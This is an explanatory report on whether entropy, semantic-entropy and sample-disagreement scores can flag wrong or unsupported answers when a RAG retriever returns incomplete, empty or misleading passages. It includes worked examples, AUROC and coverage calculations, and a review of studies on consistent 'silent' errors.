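# Can uncertainty scores detect wrong answers when retrieval is incomplete?

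## Retrieval, missing evidence and uncertainty scores

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages from a document collection before it answers a question. Without retrieval, the model can use only its parametric memory, which is what it learned in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this memory stops at a cut-off date and holds little about internal documents or specialised regulations. Organisations therefore supply their own contracts, medical records or manuals and expect the answers to come from those.

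The retriever, the part of the system that fetches passages, often finds only some of the information needed to answer a question. The model usually writes a fluent answer anyway. An uncertainty score is a number computed from the model's outputs that should be higher when an answer is more likely to be wrong. Common versions use entropy (how widely the model's possible answers spread), disagreement between repeated answers to the same question, or token probability (how likely the model rated the words it wrote). If such a score worked, a clinic or a law office could accept answers with low scores and pass the rest to a person.

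### From question to answer

Before receiving questions, a typical system cuts its documents into passages and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. The retriever then turns each question into a vector and picks the few passages nearest to it. The system puts these passages in the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) supplied five Wikipedia passages with their titles, then the question, then a cue for a one-line answer. They also told the model in the prompt that the passages might not include the answer.

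*The Hitchhiker's Guide* writes the whole process as a sum over documents:

P(a | q) = Σ_d P(a | q, d) × P(d | q)

Here q is the question, a is an answer and d is a document. P(d | q) is the probability that the retriever returns d, and P(a | q, d) is the probability that the model gives answer a when given q and d. Retrieval adds text to the input but removes nothing from the trained model that produces P(a | q, d), so the model can still use its parametric memory whatever the retriever returns.

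Closeness between vectors mostly reflects shared subject matter. A passage can lie very near a question and fail to answer it.

### Four retrieval states

In an invented example, someone asks which town the architect of the Tarn Street Library grew up in. Finding the answer, Ostrey, requires two facts, who the architect was and where that person grew up, and each is in a different passage.

| Retrieval state | What the retriever delivers |
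|---|---|
| Complete | "Edith Valler designed the Tarn Street Library" and "Edith Valler grew up in Ostrey" |
| Partial | Only "Edith Valler designed the Tarn Street Library" |
| Empty | Nothing, or nothing of any use |
| Misleading | "Hugo Penrose, who grew up in Carrick, designed the Tarn Street Theatre" |

Partial retrieval is a common risk with questions like this. The question never mentions Edith Valler, so a search on its wording can easily miss the passage about her childhood. Some systems search twice, using the first passage to write the second query, but this can also fail. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) attributes many failures on 2Wiki, a collection of multi-step questions, to the second search. The system found the first passage with high confidence but wrote a weak query from it and missed the other passage. Another system in the same paper based nearly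 two-fifths of its answers on incomplete evidence.

A retrieved passage can also lack the fact needed to answer the question. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) examined each step of 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions each combine two to four simpler ones. A language model acting as judge found only 49.1% of the 6,404 steps answerable from the retrieved passages. In 30.7% of steps, the supporting passage was missing. Nearly as often, the passage was retrieved but, according to the judge, did not contain the fact. A better retriever can help when a passage is missing, but it cannot add a fact to a passage that lacks it.

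With complete retrieval, the model can answer from the text if it combines the two facts correctly. With partial retrieval, it has a name but no town, so it can either decline to answer or rely on parametric memory, which may hold the right town, a wrong one, or only enough for a plausible guess. With empty retrieval, it has the same choice but less information. With misleading retrieval, it may also answer "Carrick".

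Recent models tend to follow a text that states the relevant fact. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) had models label attributes of people described in texts, some using the names of public figures. No model fell back on memory in the main test when a text contradicted what it remembered about the public figure. The models did rely on memory systematically when the text left the attribute open. Models therefore tend to answer from memory where the passages have gaps, and a reader cannot check those answers against the text.

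Whether a model declines to answer when evidence is missing depends partly on its training and partly on product design. *GRACE* (2026), which describes a method for training models to check the evidence before answering, gives an example in which one trained model identified the evidence as insufficient, supplied the missing fact from memory and answered correctly, while a weaker one could not supply the fact and replied "unknown". *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports a test of three commercial RAG products on 18 questions, each asked three times, after a check confirmed that the uploaded documents did not contain the answers. Google's product answered in 53 of the 54 trials, and the product from CustomGPT.ai, which employs the authors, answered in 9.

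Retrieval can make a model less willing to decline. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. These models are old, and current ones may have quite different rates. Even when the passages did not contain enough for a definite answer, the leading models of the time answered correctly in 35–62% of cases. Some of those were yes-or-no questions, where a guess has an even chance of being right. In others, the passages contained some of the chain of facts needed and the model supplied the rest from memory.

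The outcome therefore depends on both the model's own knowledge and the retrieved documents. *IRB* (2026) sorts cases by both: "redundant" when the model can answer correctly on its own and retrieval is accurate, "resilience" when the model can answer correctly on its own but retrieval is wrong, "augmentation" when only retrieval provides the answer, and "hopeless" when neither does. On questions with a false premise, plainly irrelevant documents sometimes even helped, because the model ignored them and detected the false premise from its own knowledge.

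A wrong passage is harder to discard when it looks right. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) gives a real example, where the question was which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion honours. The reference answer is Seti I, but the retriever focused on Ramesses II, the pharaoh of an adjacent temple, and the model answered "Ramesses II".

### Incorrect answers and unsupported answers

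An answer is incorrect if it is false when judged against a reference answer. It is unsupported if the retrieved passages do not establish it, even if it is true. Answers to the library question can be correct or incorrect and supported or unsupported, in any combination.

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Both passages arrive and the model answers "Ostrey" | Only the passage naming Valler arrives, and the model recalls "Ostrey" from training |
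| Incorrect | The passage naming Valler arrives with a faulty profile that places her childhood in Marlin, and the model answers "Marlin" | Only the passage naming Valler arrives, and the model answers "Leeds" |

The answer "Carrick", taken from the passage about the theatre, is wrong. It is also unsupported, because that passage contains nothing about the library's architect. A checker that only searched the retrieved text for the word "Carrick" would accept it.

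Correct but unsupported answers are common enough to matter. In the test by Do Rosario and colleagues, Google's product gave 53 answers, of which 33 were correct, although the documents contained none of them. Fadeeva and colleagues broke long answers from a small Llama model into single claims and found that 91.0% of the claims were true and 62.6% were unsupported. This shows that many claims can be both true and unsupported, but it is little evidence of how often a model goes beyond its passages without being asked to, because the prompt for long answers told the model to draw equally on the passages and its own knowledge.

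Writers use "hallucination" for either fault and disagree about which one a detector should catch. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that omission from the retrieved passages does not make a true statement a hallucination. The detector in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) predicts whether the retrieved text supports the answer. When only the first passage is retrieved, "Ostrey" counts as a success under one rule and a failure under the other. The model's output is the same in both cases, so its uncertainty score is too.

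### How much of the model a score needs

Many organisations rent a model over the internet and receive only its text, so they cannot compute many of the scores. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detection methods, distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box methods use only the text, for example by prompting the model to state its confidence or by comparing several answers to the same question. Gray-box methods also need the model's probabilities. One example is perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer's words are under the model, on average. White-box methods read internal states such as activations, so in practice the operator must be able to run and inspect the model. Li and colleagues found that more access raises the best achievable performance but does not guarantee a reliable gain.

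Other authors classify these methods differently. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, use only two groups and call methods based on token probabilities "white-box". Semantic entropy groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Julka calls it a black-box method, while Li and colleagues call it gray-box. Both labels are defensible because the method has two versions. One counts the answers in each group and needs only their text, while the other weights them by the probabilities the model assigned.

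Anyone choosing a score should therefore check what it takes as input rather than rely on its name. This matters in practice in medicine, where recent reviews report heavy use of proprietary models, according to Julka.

### AUROC and coverage

Suppose a system answers five questions and a score rates each answer.

| Answer | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | Correct |
| B | 0.3 | Correct |
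| C | 0.4 | Incorrect |
| D | 0.6 | Correct |
| E | 0.9 | Incorrect |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good answer. Two errors and three good answers make six pairs. E scores higher than all three good answers and C scores higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

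An AUROC below 0.5 means that errors tend to get lower uncertainty scores than good answers. Ansari and Agrahari measured an AUROC of 0.200 for perplexity in one test where the model received a single passage, counting unsupported answers as errors.

AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the answers. To act on a score, an operator also has to pick a cut-off, which determines coverage, the share of questions the system answers instead of declining or passing to a person. Answering all five questions gives 100% coverage and 60% accuracy. Accepting only scores below 0.5 keeps A, B and C, for 60% coverage and 67% accuracy. A cut-off of 0.35 keeps only A and B, both correct, for 40% coverage and 100% accuracy.

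If the score measures disagreement and the model gives the same wrong answer to question C every time, C's score changes to 0. With the other scores unchanged, the AUROC falls to 0.5. Worse, C now has the lowest score, so any cut-off that accepts at least one answer accepts C.

Filtering answers for high accuracy can greatly reduce coverage. Julka accepted an answer only when separate checks on the repeated answers, the passages and the retrieval step all rated it low-risk. Accuracy was 91.9% among accepted answers, compared with 69.7% when the system accepted everything. Coverage was only 7.7%, so the usefulness of this approach depends on who handles the other 92.3%.

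### Four positions

Researchers have taken four positions on whether an uncertainty score can detect a wrong answer when the retriever returns only part of the evidence, none of it, or a passage about the wrong thing.

Two 2026 papers give evidence that the scores are useful warnings. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* found that entropy rose steadily as the experimenters removed context, and *Beyond the Context Window* found that high-entropy RAG answers were far more often hallucinated. Julka argues, as do Soudani and colleagues, that retrieval makes the scores misleading, because a bad passage can produce the same wrong answer every time and because added text tends to lower the scores even when it is irrelevant. Ansari and Agrahari hold that the scores work only when the passages constrain the answer, so that the model assigns a low probability to unsupported claims. The work of Joren and colleagues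 supports separately checking whether the passages provide sufficient context, meaning enough information for a definite answer.

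## The case for entropy and disagreement as warnings of error

Suppose a model is asked where the designer of the Tarn Street Library grew up, and the retrieved text identifies the designer but not the town. If the model never learned the town, it has to guess. The case for uncertainty scores is that guessing can be detected, because the model divides its probability among several towns and names different ones when asked ten times. The standard scores are all meant to measure this spread, but they use different methods and inputs.

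### Scores from token probabilities

At each position in an answer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Token entropy measures how widely it spreads them:

H_t = −Σ_w p_t(w) × log p_t(w)

Here p_t(w) is the probability of token w at position t. The entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. Researchers usually score a whole answer by the average or maximum of H_t over its tokens. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training data often mentioned him puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", many occupations are about equally likely, and the one the model generates may well be false.

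Perplexity uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_T:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ_t log p_t)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.41. If every token had probability 1, the perplexity would be 1. Dividing by T keeps long answers from scoring worse just because they have more tokens. Many papers leave out the exponential and use the mean negative log-probability, which ranks answers in the same order.

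Some providers return only a few of the token probabilities. Manakul and colleagues received probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position from GPT-3, and had to compute entropy from those. Using another model's probabilities instead worked badly. The mean negative log-probability from GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings of how false its passages were, but the correlation was only 0.22 when the score was computed with LLaMA, a model the researchers could run themselves.

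Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning. A model may give nearly all its probability to one town but split it between "Ostrey" and "She grew up in Ostrey", which raises the entropy even though both answers name the same place.

### Scores from repeated answers

Semantic entropy removes the variation in wording. In the version of Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the model answers the same question several times. A second language model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The score is the entropy over groups:

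P(c) = Σ_{s in c} P(s)

SE = −Σ_c P(c) × log P(c)

P(s) is the probability the model gave to the answer s, and P(c) is the sum of P(s) over the answers in group c, rescaled so that the groups sum to 1. The count-based version, discrete semantic entropy, replaces P(c) with the share of answers in group c, so it needs only the text of the answers.

Suppose the library question, asked ten times with only the passage that names Edith Valler, brings six answers of "Leeds", three of "Ostrey" and one of "Marlin". The count-based score is

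−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers give 0. Ten different answers give ln 10, or 2.30, the highest score ten samples can produce.

SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, scores one answer against the others. The model writes a main answer and then N further samples, and a small model trained to recognise contradictions compares each sample with each sentence r of the main answer:

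S(r) = (1/N) × Σ_n P(contradiction | r, sample n)

If the main answer is "Leeds", four of the ten samples above contradict it, so the rate is 0.4. For a main answer of "Marlin", the rate would be 0.9.

Sorting answers into strictly separate groups loses information when two answers are partly alike, such as "Olympia" and "Greece". *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) therefore treats the m answers as points in a network and gives each pair a similarity w_ij between 0 and 1. The similarity can come from an entailment model or from the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct words two answers share by the number of distinct words across both. Three scores can be calculated from this network, all using only the text of the answers.

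- **Degree.** The degree of answer i is D_i = Σ_j w_ij, its total similarity to all the answers, itself included. The score is 1 − (1/m²) × Σ_i D_i, which is the average dissimilarity between answers.
- **Sum of eigenvalues.** With W as the table of similarities and D as the table with the degrees on its diagonal, the normalised Laplacian is L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2). If its eigenvalues are λ_1 to λ_m, the score is Σ_k max(0, 1 − λ_k). It approximates the number of distinct meanings and equals that number when the answers fall into clean groups.
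- **Eccentricity.** The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues supply coordinates v_i for each answer, so that similar answers lie close together. The score is √(Σ_i |v_i − v̄|²), where v̄ is the centre of all the points.

The table shows the text-only scores for the library example. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise.

| Score | Answers split 6, 3 and 1 | Ten identical answers |
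|---|---|---|
| Count-based semantic entropy | 0.90 | 0 |
| Contradiction rate of the commonest answer | 0.4 | 0 |
| Degree | 0.54 | 0 |
| Sum of eigenvalues | 3 | 1 |
| Eccentricity | 1.41 | 0 |

Apart from the contradiction rate, each number in the table describes the question as a whole, so it is the same for "Leeds" and "Marlin". Lin and colleagues point out that an operator usually wants to judge one particular answer. Dividing an answer's degree by m gives that answer its own score, which is 0.6 for "Leeds" and 0.1 for "Marlin". In their tests, such answer-level scores generally predicted whether a single answer was correct better than question-level scores did.

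Stated confidence is the score that takes the least computation. The operator asks the model how sure it is and subtracts the reply from 1. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) collected these replies as both numerical probabilities and verbal expressions of likelihood. A related method, P(True), asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "true" as the score, which requires token probabilities or many repeated queries. The main weakness of self-assessment is overconfidence, the subject of *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026).

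### Why a guess should vary

A model usually samples each token from its predicted probabilities, so repeated answers to the same question show how its probability is divided among meanings. If meaning c has probability p_c, the chance that ten samples all agree is Σ_c p_c^10. If five towns are equally likely, all ten samples name the same town about once in two million attempts. If one town has a probability of 0.9, all ten agree about 35% of the time. Disagreement is therefore almost certain to appear when the model is guessing evenly among several answers, but appears less often when it strongly favors one.

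Agreement between samples shows only that the model strongly prefers one answer. Whether that preference indicates truth depends on what the model learned. Manakul and colleagues argue that a model will repeat the same facts about a subject it was trained on, while the facts it invents will differ between samples. They tested this on 238 biographical passages written by GPT-3, in which human annotators found something false in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The rate at which samples contradicted the sentences correlated at 0.74 with the human ratings of whole passages, compared with 0.57 for token probabilities. Asking a language model whether each sample supported the sentence raised the correlation to 0.78, and replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article raised it to 0.86.

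Answers can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Lin and colleagues mention the question of when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. In 2023, both 2017 and 2018 were defensible answers, because the team won the 2017 season's final in February 2018. High uncertainty can come from an ambiguous question or from missing knowledge, and none of the scores above separates the two.

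### The founding result

Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known evidence in *Nature*. They tested six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five question sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and arithmetic word problems. This gave 30 combinations of model and question set, each with 400 test questions. For each question, they sampled ten answers to calculate the entropy and one more at a low temperature, a setting that favours the most likely tokens. GPT-4 compared that last answer with the reference answer, and the researchers checked its judgments against human ones.

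Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy over whole answers, which ignores meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. Semantic entropy's score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The trained classifier did worse on question sets it had not seen in training, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training. The count-based version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the version that uses probabilities, so the method also suits hosted models that don't provide them.

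Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The definition excludes consistent errors, whether they come from a common misconception the model learned or from systematically bad reasoning. The test counted these consistent errors too. The researchers therefore regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, and conclude from it that confabulations made up a large part of these models' errors.

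To test longer answers, the researchers split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. They wrote questions that each claim would answer and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. The count-based score identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The researchers also set the score to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "not provided" or "unknown". A model that lacks a passage is especially likely to refuse, and without this rule ten identical refusals would score 0, the same as ten identical confident answers.

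None of these tests involved retrieval. Some of the question sets come with passages that contain the answers, but Farquhar and colleagues withheld them because models given the passages made too few errors to study. Lin and colleagues came closer to testing retrieval with CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage. LLaMA's accuracy on these questions, averaged over all possible cut-offs, was 81.3% with the eigenvalue score, compared with 62.5% for random filtering and 86.3% for a perfect ranking. That was nearly as good as their result without passages on TriviaQA, where accepting only the more certain half of the answers raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%. Disagreement can thus remain informative when the model is given text, at least for an early model and a passage that contains the answer.

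### Entropy in a working retrieval system

*Beyond the Context Window* provides the most direct evidence from RAG. Its system drafts an answer from the retrieved passages and averages the entropy of the first 30 tokens. If the average is below 1.2, the system keeps the draft. Otherwise it gives the whole document collection to a long-context model, which costs far more.

The researchers found a correlation of 0.85 between entropy and hallucination in 2,000 RAG answers to questions about financial filings. Of the answers with entropy below 0.6, 94% were factually grounded. The hallucination rate was 72% for answers with entropy above 1.8. The researchers then inspected 100 high-entropy failures by hand and traced 67% of them to the retriever, whose top-ranked passage was on the right subject but contradicted the facts. If that pattern held generally, entropy would detect misleading retrieval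 as well as incomplete retrieval.

The way the researchers built the question set weakens that conclusion. They included misleading passages "designed to trigger high predictive entropy", so the test will tend to find that misleading passages raise entropy. An ordinary retriever also returns wrong passages that leave entropy low, and the paper doesn't indicate how many of those the set contains. The inspection also covered only high-entropy failures. It left out the 6% of low-entropy answers that were not grounded, which are the ones a system would accept.

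The paper also does not state who or what labeled the 2,000 answers, or whether "grounded" meant true or supported by the passages. It mentions RAGAS, an automatic tool for checking answers against passages, only for a subset of 500 questions. The reported correlation of 0.85 looks high given the two percentages. If the hallucination rate ran from 6% at low entropy to 72% at high entropy, the correlation between entropy and individual yes-or-no labels could not exceed about 0.7. Either the rate climbs well above 72% at the highest entropy values, or the 0.85 describes average rates within bands of entropy, where averaging reduces the scatter and raises the correlation.

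The system's results on public benchmarks are less likely to reflect a favourable test set. On LongBench v2, a set of tasks with very long documents, plain RAG scored 41.2%, the long-input model 58.4% and the combined system 56.9%. The combined system sent only 18.2% of all questions to the long-input model and cut costs by about 70%. If the same share applied on LongBench v2, roughly six in seven of those questions must have changed from wrong to right, which implies very accurate selection because the long-input model failed on more than two-fifths of the benchmark. That would be an impressive result for a single cut-off on token entropy, and it needs replication on another system.

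### Deciding when to retrieve

Developers also use uncertainty before retrieval, to decide whether a question needs it. The model drafts an answer from parametric memory, and the system searches only if the draft's uncertainty score exceeds a cut-off. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that retrieval reduces uncertainty by supplying missing knowledge but adds some when the passages are irrelevant, insufficient or in conflict. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), which measures uncertainty as the draft's mean negative log-probability, found that accuracy without retrieval fell steadily as the researchers included drafts with higher uncertainty.

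*To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (Dhole, 2025) applied the idea to questions that need two steps of reasoning. An old GPT-3 model drafted its answer one sentence at a time, and the system searched Wikipedia if a draft sentence's uncertainty was too high. Dhole ran each method three times on 75 questions. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer.

| Method | Searches per question | F1 |
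|---|---|---|
| Always retrieve | 4.6 | 0.581 |
| Retrieve on high eccentricity | 2.2 | 0.561 |
| Retrieve on high degree score (Jaccard) | 1.9 | 0.524 |

Eccentricity thus halved the number of searches with little apparent loss in F1. The difference in F1 is hard to interpret with so few questions, since the three eccentricity runs alone ranged from 0.525 to 0.594. In a pilot with about 25 questions, eccentricity beat constant retrieval.

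A much larger comparison found that uncertainty scores reduced searching on some kinds of question and barely reduced it on others. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 uncertainty scores and eight purpose-built systems with Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 questions from each of six datasets. On TriviaQA, a trigger based on the similarity of repeated answers ran searches for only 22% of questions and reached 64.6% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for never searching and 61.0% for always searching. On Natural Questions, it ran searches for 58% of questions and reached 51.2% accuracy, compared with 49.6% for always searching.

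On the three question sets that require several steps, the five best scores triggered a search for at least 90% of questions, and on MuSiQue for 99% or more. Accuracy there barely differed from constant retrieval. Searching was usually justified, because the small model could rarely answer such questions unaided, but the scores avoided few searches. On 2Wiki, systems that searched repeatedly reached up to 45.6%, compared with 38.4% for the best uncertainty trigger. The scores also take more compute than they seem to. The paper's count of model calls appears to omit the repeated samples that similarity scores need, and *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) estimates that semantic entropy takes 5 to 10 times as much compute as token entropy.

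Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured how well the scores predicted whether the model could answer correctly without retrieval. The AUROC of the five best scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.74 across the six sets, so they were useful but well short of reliable. The model had no passages in this test, which makes it most similar to empty retrieval.

Two papers suggest that the choice of score matters a good deal. In *CWM* (2026), the token entropy of the input had a correlation of only 0.12 to 0.21 with the benefit of retrieving across three models, while a perplexity score reached 0.34 to 0.46. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence and used that confidence to decide when to search. This method outperformed FLARE and DRAGIN, two established systems that use token probabilities, and searched far less often. Training may therefore overcome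 some of the weakness of stated confidence.

### Combining semantic and token signals

Semantic entropy misses a wrong answer when all the samples share its meaning. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) found that the samples formed a single meaning group in 39% to 99% of hallucinated cases across seven question sets. Token probabilities might still reveal some of these errors, because a model can write the same wrong date ten times while giving it only a modest probability.

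The researchers, who work at the bank BNY, tested several combinations. Their TopK score adds two quantities:

U = (1/N) × Σ_i H_i + Var_i(ℓ_i)

H_i is the average token entropy of answer i, computed from the k most likely tokens, and ℓ_i is its average log-probability. The score rises when token predictions within answers are uncertain or when the model's confidence varies widely between answers. CoCoA, an earlier method, multiplies one answer's negative log-probability by that answer's average dissimilarity from the samples. A third method, Stacked, trains a classifier on both kinds of signal, which requires labelled examples from the intended use.

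With GPT-5.4, count-based semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 on the seven question sets, far below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for older models. TopK ranged from 0.56 to 0.81, even though the provider returned only one candidate per token, which reduced H_i to 0 and left only the variance. Across all 26 pairings of model and question set, Stacked was best or tied for best in 11 and came within 0.05 of the best method in 20. The question sets had only 30 to 200 examples each, and on every set the best method's confidence interval overlapped another method's.

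Semantic entropy may have performed poorly partly because of how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They compared numerical representations of the texts and merged those above a similarity threshold, whereas Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the answers implied each other. Two financial summaries that differ in one figure can easily pass such a threshold. On the financial summaries, a score that used the same similarities without grouping reached 0.750, compared with 0.492 for the grouped version, so the samples evidently varied and the grouping discarded that variation.

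Token signals did not catch every error. Among the hallucinated answers with a single meaning, 21% to 56%, depending on the question set, had a lower TopK score than the typical good answer. The model was both consistent and confident in those cases, so combining the two signals cannot detect these errors.

### Between no passages and complete passages

Uncertainty scores can be useful even if they miss some errors, as long as wrong answers tend to vary enough more than right ones to justify checking the uncertain answers. The evidence for this is strongest when the model answers from memory alone, and the CoQA results extend it to questions with a complete passage.

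Partial retrieval lies between these conditions. A direct test would remove one passage from questions that need two and measure whether the score still separates correct from incorrect answers. None of the experiments above did this. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* removed context and reported that average entropy rose, but an operator cannot tell from a higher average which answers are wrong. The remaining passage may also suggest a plausible wrong town, and the model may then name that town in all ten samples, making a silent error.

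## The case that repeated sampling misses retrieval errors

Suppose that, for the question about the library, the retriever returns the passage about the Tarn Street Theatre, and the model answers "Carrick". Asking nine more times will not expose the error if the same passage comes back each time and the model reads it the same way. Julka calls this failure retrieval-state lock-in and argues that it limits every score based on disagreement, however it is calculated. The mathematics behind the argument is simple and correct, but it is harder to establish how often the failure occurs and how much of it retrieval causes.

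### Why fixed passages hide an error

In RAG, an answer's overall probability is the average of its probabilities under each set of passages the retriever might return, weighted by how likely each set is. Samples can disagree because the model gives different answers from the same passages or because the retriever returns different passages. If one set has a probability α close to 1, the passages rarely change, so further samples test only the model's wording and its choices given that evidence. Julka shows that no answer's overall probability can differ by more than 1 − α from its probability given the dominant passages alone. With α = 0.95, the gap is at most five percentage points.

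In the library example, suppose the retriever returns the theatre passage with probability α and the two right passages otherwise. If the model always answers "Carrick" from the theatre passage and "Ostrey" from the right passages, the entropy of the answers is −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α).

| Probability of the theatre passage | Entropy | Chance that five samples all give "Carrick" |
|---|---|---|
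| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | ln 2 = 0.69 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 59% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

The entropy is 0 whether retrieval always returns the right passages or always returns the wrong one. A system that retrieves once and samples several answers from the same prompt has α = 1 by construction, so its samples can never reveal that another search would have led to a different answer.

Julka writes that no number of samples lets a disagreement score rank errors from a fixed, defective retrieval. That is true only if the model also gives the same answer nearly every time, whether it relies on the passages or, when there are none, on its memory. With partial retrieval, the passage naming Edith Valler may come back every time while the model still guesses "Leeds", "Ostrey" and "Marlin", and a disagreement score can flag the error because those answers differ.

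### How often wrong answers were silent

Julka measured this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, which answered each question five times at a temperature of 1.0. The questions came from two medical sets and four sets of multi-step questions about Wikipedia. The system repeated the search for every sample, so the retrieved passages could vary.

The study compared two kinds of retrieval. Dense retrieval is the usual vector search. Graph retrieval uses a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and other entities that a model has extracted from the passages. It matches names in the question to entities, follows the links between them and collects the attached passages. If it finds no good match, it uses dense retrieval instead.

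Julka counted an error as silent if all five answers had the same meaning and their vectors were practically identical. In the table, overlap is the Jaccard index of the passages retrieved for two samples, averaged over all pairs. An overlap of 1 means every sample received the same passages.

| Question set | Silent errors, dense | Overlap, dense | Silent errors, graph | Overlap, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
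| PubMedQA (biomedical) | 84% of 25 | 1.00 | 67% of 27 | 0.99 |
| RealMedQA (clinical) | 9% of 11 | 0.95 | 8% of 12 | 0.56 |
| HotpotQA | 59% of 78 | 0.90 | 46% of 94 | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA, shared collection | 45% of 58 | 0.83 | 18% of 73 | 0.52 |
| 2Wiki | 79% of 61 | 0.84 | 55% of 76 | 0.80 |
| MuSiQue | 51% of 47 | 0.90 | 42% of 57 | 0.68 |
| All sets | 59% of 280 | | 42% of 339 | |

An operator who sent every answer with any detectable disagreement for human review would therefore still have missed 59% of the errors under dense retrieval. Under a looser definition of agreement that allows one of the five answers to differ, the pooled shares rise to 84% for dense and 69% for graph retrieval.

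The rates differ so much between sets that the pooled figures are a poor guide to any particular system. PubMedQA accepts only "yes", "no" or "maybe", which makes it easy for samples to agree, and each clinical percentage reflects a single silent error. The correctness labels came from GPT-4o-mini itself. A second judge, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with 92% to 99% of them on the sets with free-text answers, which makes gross mislabelling unlikely, but no human expert checked them.

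Some of these errors might have shown disagreement with more than five samples. To check, Julka drew 20 samples for 100 of the 2Wiki questions with dense retrieval, and 68% of the errors were still silent, with all 20 samples agreeing. An answer needs a probability of about 0.98 to have a two-in-three chance of appearing in all 20 samples. For most of these errors, then, the model had almost no chance of producing a different answer, and drawing more samples would not have helped.

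Disagreement between answers still helped separate right answers from wrong ones in these runs. Julka's main disagreement score measures how far apart the answers' vectors are after subtracting what they share with the question. Its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.67 with dense retrieval and between 0.63 and 0.81 with graph retrieval. On five of the six sets, it ranked the graph system's errors better than Julka's separate checks on the passages and the graph did. Right answers were probably unanimous even more often than wrong ones. A high score was therefore a reasonable cause for concern, but a score of zero was much weaker evidence of a right answer than it appeared to be.

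### Empty retrieval and wrong but coherent retrieval

Lock-in can occur when every search returns nothing and one wrong answer is strongly encoded in the model's parametric memory. In the other form, the passages are consistent with one another but are about the wrong person, place or step of the question.

The question about the temple in front of the Osireion is an example of the second form. Ramesses II completed Seti I's temple and built his own nearby, so the graph links both kings to the site. All five answers wrongly named Ramesses II. Dense retrieval led to the same error. According to an automatic check, every retrieved passage contradicted the answer, so the samples agreed even though the prompt contained evidence against them.

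Another of Julka's cases is closer to partial retrieval. The question asked for the paternal grandfather of Uskhal Khan, a Mongol ruler. The search stopped at his father, Toghon Temür, and every sample gave the father's name. In a worse case, the question asked which country skipped the 1991 Baltic Cup, a football tournament. The reference answer is Belarus, but the model always answered "Estonia". The automatic check rated the passages as supporting "Estonia", so neither the samples nor that check revealed the error.

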